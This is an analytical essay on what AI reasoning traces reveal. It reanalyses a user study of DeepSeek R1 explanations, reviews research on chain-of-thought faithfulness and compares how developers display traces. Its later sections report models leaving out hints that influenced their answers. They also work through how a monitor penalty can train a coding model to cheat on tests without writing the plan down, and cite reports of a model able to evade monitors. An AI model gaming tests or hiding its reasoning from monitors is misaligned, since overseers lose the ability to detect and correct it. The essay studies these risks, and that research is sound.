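The first two columns of the table below are the published acceptance rates, and the other columns are calculated from them. "False trust" is the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong.

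| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | d′ | Leniency (λ) | "False trust" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 47.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 41.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 43.6% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 43.9% |
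| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations are "persuasive but not informative", meaning that they make people accept more answers, right or wrong. The table doesn't support this for the trace. Compared with people who saw only the answer, people who saw the trace accepted 14.6 points more of the right answers and practically the same share of the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation fits the description slightly better because it raised acceptance of wrong answers by 3.8 points, but it also raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6.

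By the paper's definition, false trust was highest when participants saw only the answer, but its introduction also states that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust over that level. The paper acknowledges the discrepancy in a footnote and suggests that participants knew too little to judge an answer on its own.

The trace and the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about equally, with a d′ of 0.57 for the trace and 0.54 for the explanation, although the paper says only the two-sided explanation genuinely improved it. If the assumptions behind d′ hold, someone shown one right and one wrong answer would pick the right one about 65% of the time with either text, and 54% of the time with neither. The two-sided explanation and the summary both led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than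 the answer-only group did. The paper wrongly says that only the two-sided explanation had this effect.

The main difference between the two groups was that people who saw the trace accepted more answers than people who saw the two-sided explanation, by about 7 percentage points for both right and wrong answers. Which is better depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With half the answers wrong, the two-sided explanation is better if accepting a wrong answer does slightly more harm than rejecting a right one. If only 5% of answers were wrong and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accepting a wrong answer would have to do about 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

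### How certain the differences are

All of these differences are uncertain. Each percentage in the first two columns is based on about 100 judgments (96 judgments from 24 participants would fit the rates for the answer-only and two-sided groups). Acceptance of wrong answers was 7.3 points lower with the two-sided explanation than with the answer alone, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 21 points lower to 7 points higher. The interval for the improvement in d′ from showing the trace is about −0.1 to 0.9. Even the difference in leniency between the trace and the two-sided explanation could be due to chance.

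These intervals understate the uncertainty because they treat every judgment as independent. Each participant judged four wrong answers, and someone who is generally trusting will tend to accept several of them. The results also depend on the choice of problems, because four of the eight were the same for everyone and R1 was wrong on two of those, so half of each group's judgments on wrong answers were about the same two problems.

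Palod and colleagues also fitted a regression that allows for differences between participants and problems, and found two significant effects on people's judgments. First, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided explanation as with the two-sided one (95% interval 1.11 to 2.70). The raw counts, 58 of 100 and 45 of 96, give an odds ratio of 1.57 with an interval of 0.89 to 2.75, which includes 1 (no difference). Allowing for repeated judgments by the same person would normally widen that interval, so it is odd that the published one is narrower. Second, overall accuracy was lower with the answer alone than with the two-sided explanation, but this result has the same problem. These were two of twelve comparisons, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that number of tests.

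Combining the four groups that saw some text gives a larger sample. Together they accepted 70.7% of right answers and 52.5% of wrong ones, compared with 60.4% and 54.2% for the group that saw only the answer. The gain on right answers is just short of statistical significance, so the experiment gives weak evidence that reading some text helped, and no evidence that it made people accept more wrong answers. Whichever text they read, though, people accepted around half of the wrong answers, so it gave them little protection against the model's errors.

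### Familiarity with the problem

Palod and colleagues also report how often people judged R1's answers correctly depending on how well they knew the problem:

| Shown with the answer | "I know the answer" | "I might be able to solve it" | "I cannot solve this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |
| Reasoning summary | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
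| One-sided explanation | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Two-sided explanation | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |

People who said they knew the answer did best without any explanation, as one would expect if they could compare R1's answer with their own. The groups in this column are probably very small. The paper doesn't give their sizes, but 61.5% and 63.6% look like 8 out of 13 and 7 out of 11, or small multiples of these.

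The other two columns are more relevant to people who need help. The two-sided explanation did best among those who thought they might solve the problem with more time. The paper also recommends it for people who can't solve the problem, but in that column the trace did slightly better on both accuracy and false trust (43.9% against 45.9%). These differences are too small to base a design on. An average over all users can mix people who need an explanation with people who don't, so a study should record who could have solved the task alone.

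### What the helpfulness ratings measured

After each problem, participants who had seen some text said whether it had helped them understand how R1 reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided explanations, 72.4% of the two-sided ones, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided explanations were written by a different model, which had seen only the problem and R1's answer and so couldn't have known how R1 reached it. The ratings therefore measured whether participants felt they understood. A test of actual understanding would need a different question, such as what R1 would do with a changed input.

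The ratings were no better as a guide to whether the answer was right. According to counts recovered from the published percentages, participants called the one-sided explanation helpful for 84 of 100 right answers and 82 of 100 wrong ones. The figures were 66 and 62 for the summary, and 62 and 51 for the trace. The trace had the lowest average rating, and its ratings varied most with whether the answer was right.

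Participants were less critical of answers when they found the trace helpful. They accepted 55 of 62 right answers (89%) and 43 of 51 wrong ones (84%) when they found it helpful, compared with 20 of 38 right answers (53%) and 11 of 49 wrong ones (22%) when they didn't. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they didn't find the trace helpful. The experiment can't show that finding a trace helpful made people careless, since the same person may have understood some problems better than others. But a company that chose between texts by their helpfulness ratings would have picked the one-sided explanation, and people accepted the most wrong answers when shown that one.

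### From a half-wrong AI to an accurate one

Palod and colleagues made half the answers wrong so that people couldn't score well just by accepting every answer. A high error rate also gives more judgments on wrong answers from the same number of participants. But many of the results don't carry over to a system that is right 95% of the time.

"False trust" depends on how many of the answers are wrong. If 5% were wrong instead of half, and people kept accepting right and wrong answers at the same rates, false trust would fall from 47.3% to 4.5% for the answer alone and from 41.9% to 3.7% for the trace, because there would be fewer wrong answers to accept. People who saw the trace would judge 74% of answers correctly and people who saw the two-sided explanation 67%, although the two groups were level when half the answers were wrong. Both groups would do worse than someone who accepted every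 answer without reading it, who would be right 95% of the time.

However, people probably wouldn't keep accepting answers at the same rates. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people looking for a target in images missed it more often when it was rare. In one experiment, 10% of the images contained targets, and individuals missed more than half of those targets. Users of an accurate AI may become equally bad at noticing its rare mistakes.

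Some of that extra leniency would be sensible. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common the signal is, on d′ and on the costs of each kind of mistake. For accepting and rejecting answers, the best leniency is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{(1-p)\,F}{p\,L}$$

where $L$ and $F$ are again the losses from accepting a wrong answer and from rejecting a right one. In the experiment, $p$ was one half and both mistakes cost 25 cents, so the best leniency was zero and all five groups were too lenient.

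In the earlier example, an undetected error wastes 60 minutes, rejecting a right answer wastes 10, and 5% of answers are wrong. With the trace's d′ of 0.57, the best leniency is about 2. At that leniency, the user would accept 99% of right answers and 96% of wrong ones, which saves about 25 minutes per 1,000 answers compared with accepting everything. That is less than two seconds per answer, far less than the time it takes to read a trace.

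The d′ measure is the most likely to carry over to a more accurate model, because it is meant to be independent of the error rate and of leniency. But it could fall if that model's mistakes are harder to spot than R1's, or if users who expect few mistakes read less carefully.

### A protocol

Someone who wants to know whether an explanation helps their own users check answers could run the following test.

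1. Recruit people like the real users, who can follow the explanation but can't simply solve the task. Ask them about each problem beforehand whether they could solve it, so that those who could can be analysed separately. If real users can search the web or run code, let the participants do so too.

2. Collect answers from the system that users will actually have, and establish independently which are right. Use many different problems, and keep the system's real mistakes instead of inventing some, because invented ones may be easier to spot.

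3. Set a known error rate close to the one in real use, and tell participants what real users would know about it. If errors are too rare to study this way, include extra ones, but then report d′ and leniency separately and check the result on a further group at the real rate.

4. Assign people at random to see the answer alone or the answer with an explanation, and draw the answers from the same set in both cases. Without an answer-only group, nobody can tell whether the explanation did anything.

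5. Ask participants to accept or reject each answer before they rate anything, then ask how confident they are. Record how long they take, since reading time is a cost.

6. Pay for correct judgments. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) notes that studies usually pay for the accuracy of the final decision, whether people worked it out themselves or followed the AI. This is suitable here, but the amounts must be large enough to matter. In the exam experiment, judging 60% of answers correctly instead of 50% earned a participant only 20 cents more in total. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one in real use, the payments should reflect that.

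7. Decide in advance which difference would be large enough to matter, and recruit enough people to detect it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in acceptance of wrong answers, each group needs about 390 independent judgments on wrong answers. For 7 points it needs about 800. If each person judges four wrong answers and their judgments are mildly correlated (0.1, as an assumption), that means roughly 130 or 260 people per group, compared with the 25 in the exam experiment. At an error rate of 5%, someone who judges 20 answers will see only one wrong one on average, so the same test would need about 390 or 800 people per group.

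8. Report acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers with their intervals, then d′ and leniency, using a method that allows for repeated judgments by the same person and on the same problem. Compare each group's accuracy with that of someone who accepts everything. If the explanation doesn't beat that policy at the real error rate and with the real costs, users would do better to accept the answers without reading it.

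## What a reasoning trace reveals about how the answer was reached

DeepSeek R1's reasoning traces may not accurately describe how it reached its answers, even if they helped people judge those answers. Researchers often treat such traces as explanations of how a model works. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 1,000 papers from the previous year that built chains of thought into a model or a dataset, 244 also presented them as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on medical AI, 16 of 42 did so. Whether this is justified depends on what the written tokens do for the model and how much the model computes without writing it down.

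### How written tokens carry work forward

Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24. It writes "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then "408". The network does each multiplication internally, but once "340" is in the text, it can use that number to produce later tokens without working it out again.

The network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can compute in a single run. It can spread a long calculation over many runs by writing down intermediate results. Levy and colleagues call this account "State over Tokens", because the tokens hold the state of an unfinished computation. They cite theoretical work showing that, at least for certain constructions, writing and rereading tokens lets a network solve problems that need more steps than one run allows.

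As with the Catalan numbers, the written results don't show how the network found them. It might have calculated 340 by doubling 17 and multiplying by ten, or it might have recalled it. A trace can also leave out whole results. Levy and colleagues imagine a version of their Catalan program that works out two numbers in each run but writes only the second, so its record would be 1, 5, 42, with half the sequence missing.

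A trace can look the same whether or not the model used a particular written step, so one way to find out is to change the step. If someone replaces 340 with 350 and the model then answers 418, it was probably adding the written numbers. If it still answers 408, it either got the product another way or corrected the mistake.

### Whether to read the trace as thought

Levy and colleagues argue that a model could write "I need to reconsider this approach" to encode something unrelated to reconsidering, just as the Catalan program could add 10 to every number it wrote. They want researchers to decode the tokens as state instead of reading them as English.

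A model could write its reasoning trace in a private code, giving words and numbers meanings other than their ordinary ones, but the claim that it does so needs evidence. If a model writes "340" as an intermediate result, the next run needs the ordinary meaning of that number, so the same token can be both state for the model and a result people can read. If a model did use a private code, outside readers would struggle to work out from its trace what it was doing, and researchers can test whether they do.

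Kambhampati and colleagues object to calling the tokens in a reasoning trace "thinking". They worry that users will take human-sounding text as a sign that the answer is good, and that researchers will take a long trace as a sign of effort. Their main example is DeepSeek's report of an "aha moment", in which R1 seemed to have a sudden realisation in the middle of a trace. A person who says "aha" has usually just changed their mind. Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a language model has no lasting internal state to change, since the run after "aha" differs from the one before it only by one extra token in the input.

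This shows that writing "aha" needn't change much. But a change could have come earlier, in the run of the network that produced the word. That run may have combined earlier results in a new way, making "aha" a likely next word. To find out, researchers have to look inside the network as it writes such words.

The position is also narrower than its title suggests. It concerns what users can learn from reading raw traces, and it doesn't rule out research into how the tokens help the model. It excludes tool calls, such as a search query or a command, because these have a meaning outside the model. A line in a trace about searching a database is therefore weaker evidence than a record of the search itself.

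### Training on the wrong traces

It is hard to say whether pages of informal English are a valid derivation. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch to find routes through mazes of 30 by 30 squares. The training traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm, in a notation that a program can check. A* gives each square $n$ that it might explore a score:

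$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

Here $g$ is the number of steps from the start and $h$ is an estimate of the steps remaining to the goal. The algorithm explores the square with the lowest score next, and the trace lists each square with its $g$ and $h$.

The researchers then trained other models on the same mazes and correct routes, but shuffled the traces so that each maze was paired with the trace for a different maze. Each model was trained on 500,000 examples. The table shows how many of 1,000 test mazes the models solved. "Tree mazes" have no loops, "random walls" have squares blocked at random, and "caves" are open spaces carved by a random walk. None of the models were trained on caves.

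| Training mazes | Training traces | Solved, same kind of maze | Solved, caves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree mazes | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Tree mazes | Correct | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Tree mazes | Shuffled | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Correct | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | Shuffled | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Training on traces helped greatly, even when the traces were shuffled so that they belonged to other mazes. Models trained on shuffled traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze they were given, yet they solved at least as many mazes as models trained on the correct ones. The reason is unclear, but part of it may be that each extra token gives the network a little more computation, whatever the token is. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that consistency matters more than meaning, because accuracy fell when they shuffled only some of the traces and recovered when they shuffled most of them.

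The experiment shows that a model can benefit from writing a trace unrelated to its problem. It doesn't show that the models with correct traces didn't use theirs. To test that, researchers would need to alter a step in one of those traces and see whether the route changed. Large language models also learn from text in which the steps usually belong to the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they fine-tuned a pretrained 8-billion-parameter model, though they warn that its unknown earlier training makes those results harder to interpret.

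They also checked how often a correct route came with a valid trace. For the tree-maze model trained on correct traces, 97.7% of correct routes did. In a separate test with a smaller training set, the figure fell to 51.8% on problems much longer than those in training. Even rare errors could cause this drop, because a single bad operation makes a whole trace invalid. At five tokens per operation, these traces had about 850 operations, so an error rate below 0.1% per operation would be enough to invalidate half of them.

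Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't guarantee that its traces stay valid. Valmeekam and colleagues trained the models further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct routes. The random-walls model with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on its own kind of maze, but the share of its correct routes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. This decline isn't inevitable, since the tree-maze model's traces stayed about 98% valid on its own kind of maze.

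Trace length was an equally poor guide to effort. The tree-maze model wrote longer traces for problems that took A* longer when the mazes were like those in its training set, but on random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02.

### When the answer is settled

The part of a trace that a model writes after settling on an answer can't be how it chose that answer. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (Datta, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looked for the point where a model settles by cutting traces off after each sentence and making the model answer immediately. In Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model from Alibaba, the answer changed during the trace in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

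The average combines tasks with very different results. Not counting changes that lasted only a few sentences, the answer changed in 1% of cases where the model had to choose a tool, 33% of multiple-choice questions, and 77% of mathematics problems with numerical answers, where the written steps usually affected the answer.

An unchanged answer also doesn't prove that the answer was already settled. For multiple-choice questions, Datta and colleagues recorded whichever option was most probable, however slight its lead, so a model could go from 30% to 99% confidence in option B without this counting as a change. Some of the text written after the answer stopped changing may be a check that happened to confirm it. Still, most of that text was unnecessary. When the researchers used a signal from inside the network to stop the model early, they saved 500 tokens per query and accuracy fell by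 about 2%.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied confidence in two much larger models, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They trained a probe, a small classifier that estimates the probability of each final answer from the network's internal activity. They also had another language model read the trace up to the same point and identify which answer, if any, the trace had reached.

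On MMLU, a collection of exam questions that mostly require recall, the probe could often predict R1's answer almost from the start, long before the reader could. For a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe gave R1's eventual answer over 90% confidence before the trace began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's estimate stayed the same.

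The pattern was different on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As the trace went on, the probe and the reader improved at nearly the same rate for R1, with an average difference of 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with an average difference of 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU.

Boppana and colleagues call the early-settled traces "performative", but this needn't mean that R1 was pretending to reason. Training rewarded R1 mainly for right answers and gave it little reason to state one early. The reader also had to wait for R1 to commit to an answer in the trace, so part of the gap may reflect how late it did so.

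The same experiment bears on the "aha" argument. On a question about Python, R1 at first favoured the output that Python 2 would give. It then wrote that Python 3 was different, and the probe's estimate switched at about the same point. Across R1's MMLU traces, backtracking, reconsideration or sudden realisation made up 2.0% of paragraphs when the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout, and 4.5% when it was lower or varied.

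So these words are only loosely associated with real uncertainty. The paper's abstract states that they occur "almost exclusively" in traces with large internal shifts, which is a much stronger claim than a ratio of about two to one supports. The researchers also found no consistent order. Written reconsiderations sometimes tended to follow internal shifts and sometimes to precede them, and the results changed with the length of text examined. A user who sees "wait" in a trace has a weak reason to look more closely at that step.

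### Hints that the trace leaves out

Another way to test a trace is to add something to the prompt that influences the answer, then check whether the trace mentions it. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023 with models prompted to write short reasoning steps. They gave the models pairs of similar prompts, one of which favoured a particular answer, for example by including a suggestion from a supposed expert. The answers shifted, but the steps didn't mention why. In the same year, Lanham and colleagues cut steps short or inserted mistakes to see whether the answer changed. The effect varied widely by task. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* objects to this measure on the grounds that a model may depend less on its steps simply because it can already answer without them.

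Chen and colleagues applied the planted-hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases in which the model used the hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. A model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

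Young then tested 12 models, most with openly available weights and some of them flagships of early 2026. The models answered 498 questions with and without hints, over 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged the hint at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The rates also depend on how the cases are classified, and Young notes that three methods applied to the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

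A cruder keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Young interprets this as the models suppressing what they had recognised. A simpler explanation is that the models write the answer to address the question, which doesn't require mentioning the hint. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will miss many influences that the trace would have revealed.

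*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) covers 9,154 trials with 11 models in December 2025. Mehta asked the models to think step by step and searched their responses for mentions of a hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. Seven of the 11 were listed as chat models, so much of the evidence probably concerns steps written in the visible response and not reasoning traces. Under ordinary instructions, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials, with rates from 2.0% for GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Qwen3-235B (which had very few trials). But when Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes 99.4% of the time.

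Most of the unmentioned hints had no visible effect, though Mehta calls this gap "deliberate omission". In the trials without an instruction to report hints, 3,008 responses didn't mention the hint, and by the paper's counts only 382 of them (13%) chose the option it pointed to. One model correctly answered that GDP stands for gross domestic product even though a tag marked another option as verified, so there was no influence on its answer for it to report.

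The 382 cases in which a model silently chose the hinted option are more relevant, but the paper's figures for them are puzzling. It classes only 65 as admitted on questioning and 317 as denied, yet its confirmation rates allow only about 33 denials in those trials. Mehta asked about noticing the hint and being influenced by it in the same message, so the figures could be reconciled if, in most of the 317 cases, the model admitted noticing the hint but denied being influenced, which would be a much less reassuring kind of admission.

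The follow-up question was also leading, because it suggested there might have been hints. The search for mentions matched words such as "hint" and "notice", so "I notice no hints" would count as an acknowledgment. This may partly explain why, when Mehta told models to look for hints in questions that had none, 68.2% of responses counted as reporting one. The experiment more strongly supports the claim that visible steps leave things out than the claim that models readily admit what influenced them.

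*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) raises a broader objection to hint tests. A trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false, because many processes run in parallel inside a network and a short text can't list them all. This is a fair defence of the trace as a partial account, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know whether the model simply agreed with a professor's suggestion.

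### Problems that need written steps

Most of these hints were easy to use. A model can take in "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)" in a single pass, so it gains nothing by writing about it. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (METR, 2025) examined what happens when a hint takes work to use. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, wanted to know whether developers could detect that work by reading traces.

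The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3-235B mathematics problems that each model had failed ten times out of ten. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely. Each prompt contained one of 131 kinds of clue. In one, an email set a puzzle about a donkey eating pasta, and another email said to add 4 to its solution. The solution was 11, the length of the pasta in inches, so the answer to the mathematics problem was 15. A model that gave the right answer had almost certainly used the clue.

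METR also asked the models to solve just the clues, without writing anything first, to find out which clues needed written steps. It counted a clue as needing steps if the model gave the clue's solution a probability of 1% or less. In 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly neither showed the work nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is more lenient than the one in the earlier hint tests. In METR's example, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". A model might write about a dream of multiplying 8 by 2, and later raise the question of what 16 plus 7 is. The trace passes because it shows the arithmetic, although it gives a false source for it. When METR required the trace to acknowledge the clue, the models often failed, even on difficult clues.

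The low count of failures may also have missed some, because a language model, OpenAI's o3, judged the traces first and people reviewed only the difficult-clue traces it had flagged. METR also acknowledges that the unnatural prompt it used to make the models use the clues may have led them to mention the clues more often. But even a considerably higher failure rate would be far below the rates for easy hints.

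METR also gave o3 the problem and the model's trace and answer, without the clue, and asked whether the model had really solved the problem. o3 detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. It did almost as well with clues so easy that the models never needed to write about them, presumably because a real solution to a hard problem leaves a lot of visible work. An outside reader could hardly have done this well if these models had been writing in a private code.

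The maze experiments show that a trace can help even when it isn't about the problem, so a model that needs the tokens won't necessarily write readable steps. In METR's tests of three models, the steps were nearly always readable when the task required them. Later training could change that, as it did for the random-walls model. None of these experiments tested a closed model released in 2026, and Young's models differed from one another, which is a good reason not to assume that a new model will behave like its predecessors.

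### What a reader may infer

In the scheduling example, the trace includes the question of whether "by 10:45" refers to the start or the end of the interview. A reader can infer that this question was available to the model when it wrote the timetable, because the words were part of its input, but not that the question decided the order. The model may have settled on an order beforehand, as R1 did with its answer about the New World Order.

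A factor's absence from the trace is even weaker evidence about how the answer was reached. Suppose the user had said that their manager would like the interview in the middle, and the trace never mentioned it. The manager's wish might still have determined the timetable, just as an unmentioned hint can determine an answer. The user could learn more by asking again in a new conversation without that remark and seeing whether the order changed.

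A written step is stronger evidence of how the model reached its answer if the model needed that step to get there. In a long calculation, an intermediate figure probably did contribute to the result, so a mistake in it is a good reason to doubt the answer. In a question of simple recall, the model may have chosen its answer before it wrote about each option. Even when the figures in a long calculation are right, the trace may omit or misstate where the model got the idea for its method.

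## Choosing between the full trace, a summary and neither

A developer whose model writes a reasoning trace can show users the whole trace, a summary of it, or only the answer. Traces are often long and are only a partial record of how the model reached its answer, so users may not benefit from seeing them. Developers also have reasons for hiding traces, some of which have little to do with users.

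### What the main developers show

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it hid the model's trace and showed chatbot users a summary instead. Programmers who used o1 through its API (the interface by which other software sends requests to a model) didn't even get the summary, although they paid for every hidden token, according to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, an Asimov's Addendum newsletter post that argues for more disclosure. DeepSeek showed R1's full trace to everyone in January 2025, which was popular with users and put pressure on Western developers to do the same.

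AWS's guide to running Claude models, *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026), lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet as returning its full trace and the Claude 4 models as returning a summary. At first, Anthropic used a smaller model to summarise only the longest Claude 4 traces, about 5% of the total, and showed the rest in full, according to the system card for the first Claude 4 models, quoted in the forum thread *Are models like Opus 4.6 doing a similar thing to o1/o3*.

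That is no longer the policy. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's current guide for programmers, no setting returns the full trace. A second model writes the summary, and from Claude Opus 4.7 onwards the API leaves it out unless the programmer asks for it. With several recent models, the API may also refuse a request to repeat the model's internal reasoning in the answer.

Google seems to have moved in the same direction, since a participant in the forum thread recalled studying Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces before Google stopped showing them. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide written for GPT-5.5, says programmers can now request a summary, though some organisations may have to verify their identity first. OpenAI's hosted models don't pass on the full trace, but anyone who runs gpt-oss, a family of models OpenAI released for download, has access to it. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain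 of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to pass that trace on.

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven developers showed in March 2026. The table below follows that list except for Anthropic's API, which the paper describes as returning the raw trace, because Anthropic's guide contradicts this.

| Developer | In the chat product | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
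| OpenAI | Summary | Summary, on request |
| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary, off by default on newer models |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

The three developers that show full traces also release models for download. They couldn't hide those models' traces even if they wanted to.

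### Unsafe text and copying

OpenAI says in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* that it shows only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's traces for safety reasons. If a developer doesn't train the trace to be presentable, it may contain things that the answer would leave out. For example, a model about to refuse a question about a poison might first write down facts about the poison.

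A trace can also be hard to read. Participants in the forum thread mention o3 traces with phrases such as "disclaim illusion watchers", and one quotes research in which R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (an Alibaba model) had the highest scores for illegibility. But R1's visible trace was very popular, so many users evidently tolerate some illegible text. A developer could handle unsafe content by running the same filters on traces as on answers and withholding only the traces that fail.

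Copying is a more commercial concern. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output, and the trace is a valuable part of that output. Asimov's Addendum names preventing distillation as one of OpenAI's two main motives for hiding o1's trace, and notes that OpenAI later accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to make R1. Anthropic says only that its summaries prevent "misuse".

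An experiment by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, suggests how much someone copying the model would gain. The researchers gave R1 questions about which events happened at the same time, along with the necessary facts, and collected its traces for the questions it answered correctly. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a summary and an explanation of each trace. A program produced a fourth kind of text by picking out the relevant facts, so this text was always correct. The researchers fine-tuned four small models on each kind of text and tested them on 950 questions.

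Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy for every model except Qwen3-8B, one of the four tested. Training on the summaries and explanations generally gave lower accuracy than training on the traces, but higher accuracy than training on the program's correct texts. A company that publishes only summaries therefore withholds the most useful training material, though competitors can still gain something by training on the summaries.

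This is a sound reason for a company to hide its traces, but the user gets no benefit and bears some of the downsides.

### Keeping the trace useful to monitors

OpenAI also argued in 2024 that a hidden trace would let it monitor the model. A monitor, usually another language model, reads traces for signs of misbehaviour such as cheating on a task. This works only if the model tends to write about what it is doing, and training can remove that tendency.

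Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests and subtracts a penalty when the monitor finds a plan to cheat in the trace:

$$R = T - \beta M$$

Here $T$ is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they don't, $M$ is 1 if the monitor finds a plan to cheat and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the size of the penalty. The model can't fix the program, but it can make the program print the values the tests expect. With a penalty of 0.5, an honest failure earns 0, cheating after writing down the plan earns 0.5, and cheating without mentioning it earns 1. Training favors the behavior that earns the most, so the model learns to cheat without mentioning it. A penalty of 2 would make cheating with a written plan earn less than an honest failure, but unmentioned cheating would still earn 1.

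Baker, Huizinga and colleagues named this danger in the title of a 2025 paper, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues called the chance to monitor traces "fragile" in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a paper from the same year. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-authored that paper.

Training a trace to please users could have the same effect. If users give lower ratings to traces that express doubt, and the developer trains on those ratings, the model may learn to leave out its doubts without becoming more accurate. Showing traces also gives the developer a reason to tidy them, because an embarrassing trace is bad publicity. Asimov's Addendum says OpenAI feared that disclosure would lead to this kind of moderation during training.

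Only training changes the model, though, and a developer could show users the trace without training on how they react to it. Anthropic's arrangement also avoids the problem, because a second model rewrites the trace as a summary for readers, and the first model never receives that summary. The monitoring argument is therefore a good reason not to polish the trace, but a weak reason to show users nothing.

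Hiding traces hasn't been enough to keep them useful, either. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged in the model card "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with previous models, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI wrote in a separate safety statement that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence came largely from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI had found no sign of reasoning concealed in innocent-looking text, and Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions. So a trace can become less useful for monitoring while the model's behaviour improves.

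Astra also uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same layers more than once. This lets a model do more work between written tokens, so it may not have to write down as many intermediate results. A product that relies on showing traces may therefore become less informative when its developer switches to a newer model. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

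### Monitors and users as readers

A monitor may read thousands of traces in search of one kind of behaviour, and it can work with long, repetitive ones. A user usually reads one trace, has little time, and wants to know whether to accept the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between whether anyone can see a trace and whether a given reader can detect a problem in it.

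They tested this with analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. A jury of three OpenAI models received the code, another model's reasoning trace and answer, and a reference answer, then labelled the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. For the smallest of the three models whose analyses it judged, the jury agreed with the human label in 42% of 59 cases. It would have reached 53% by always choosing "correct". Across all three models, the jury labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

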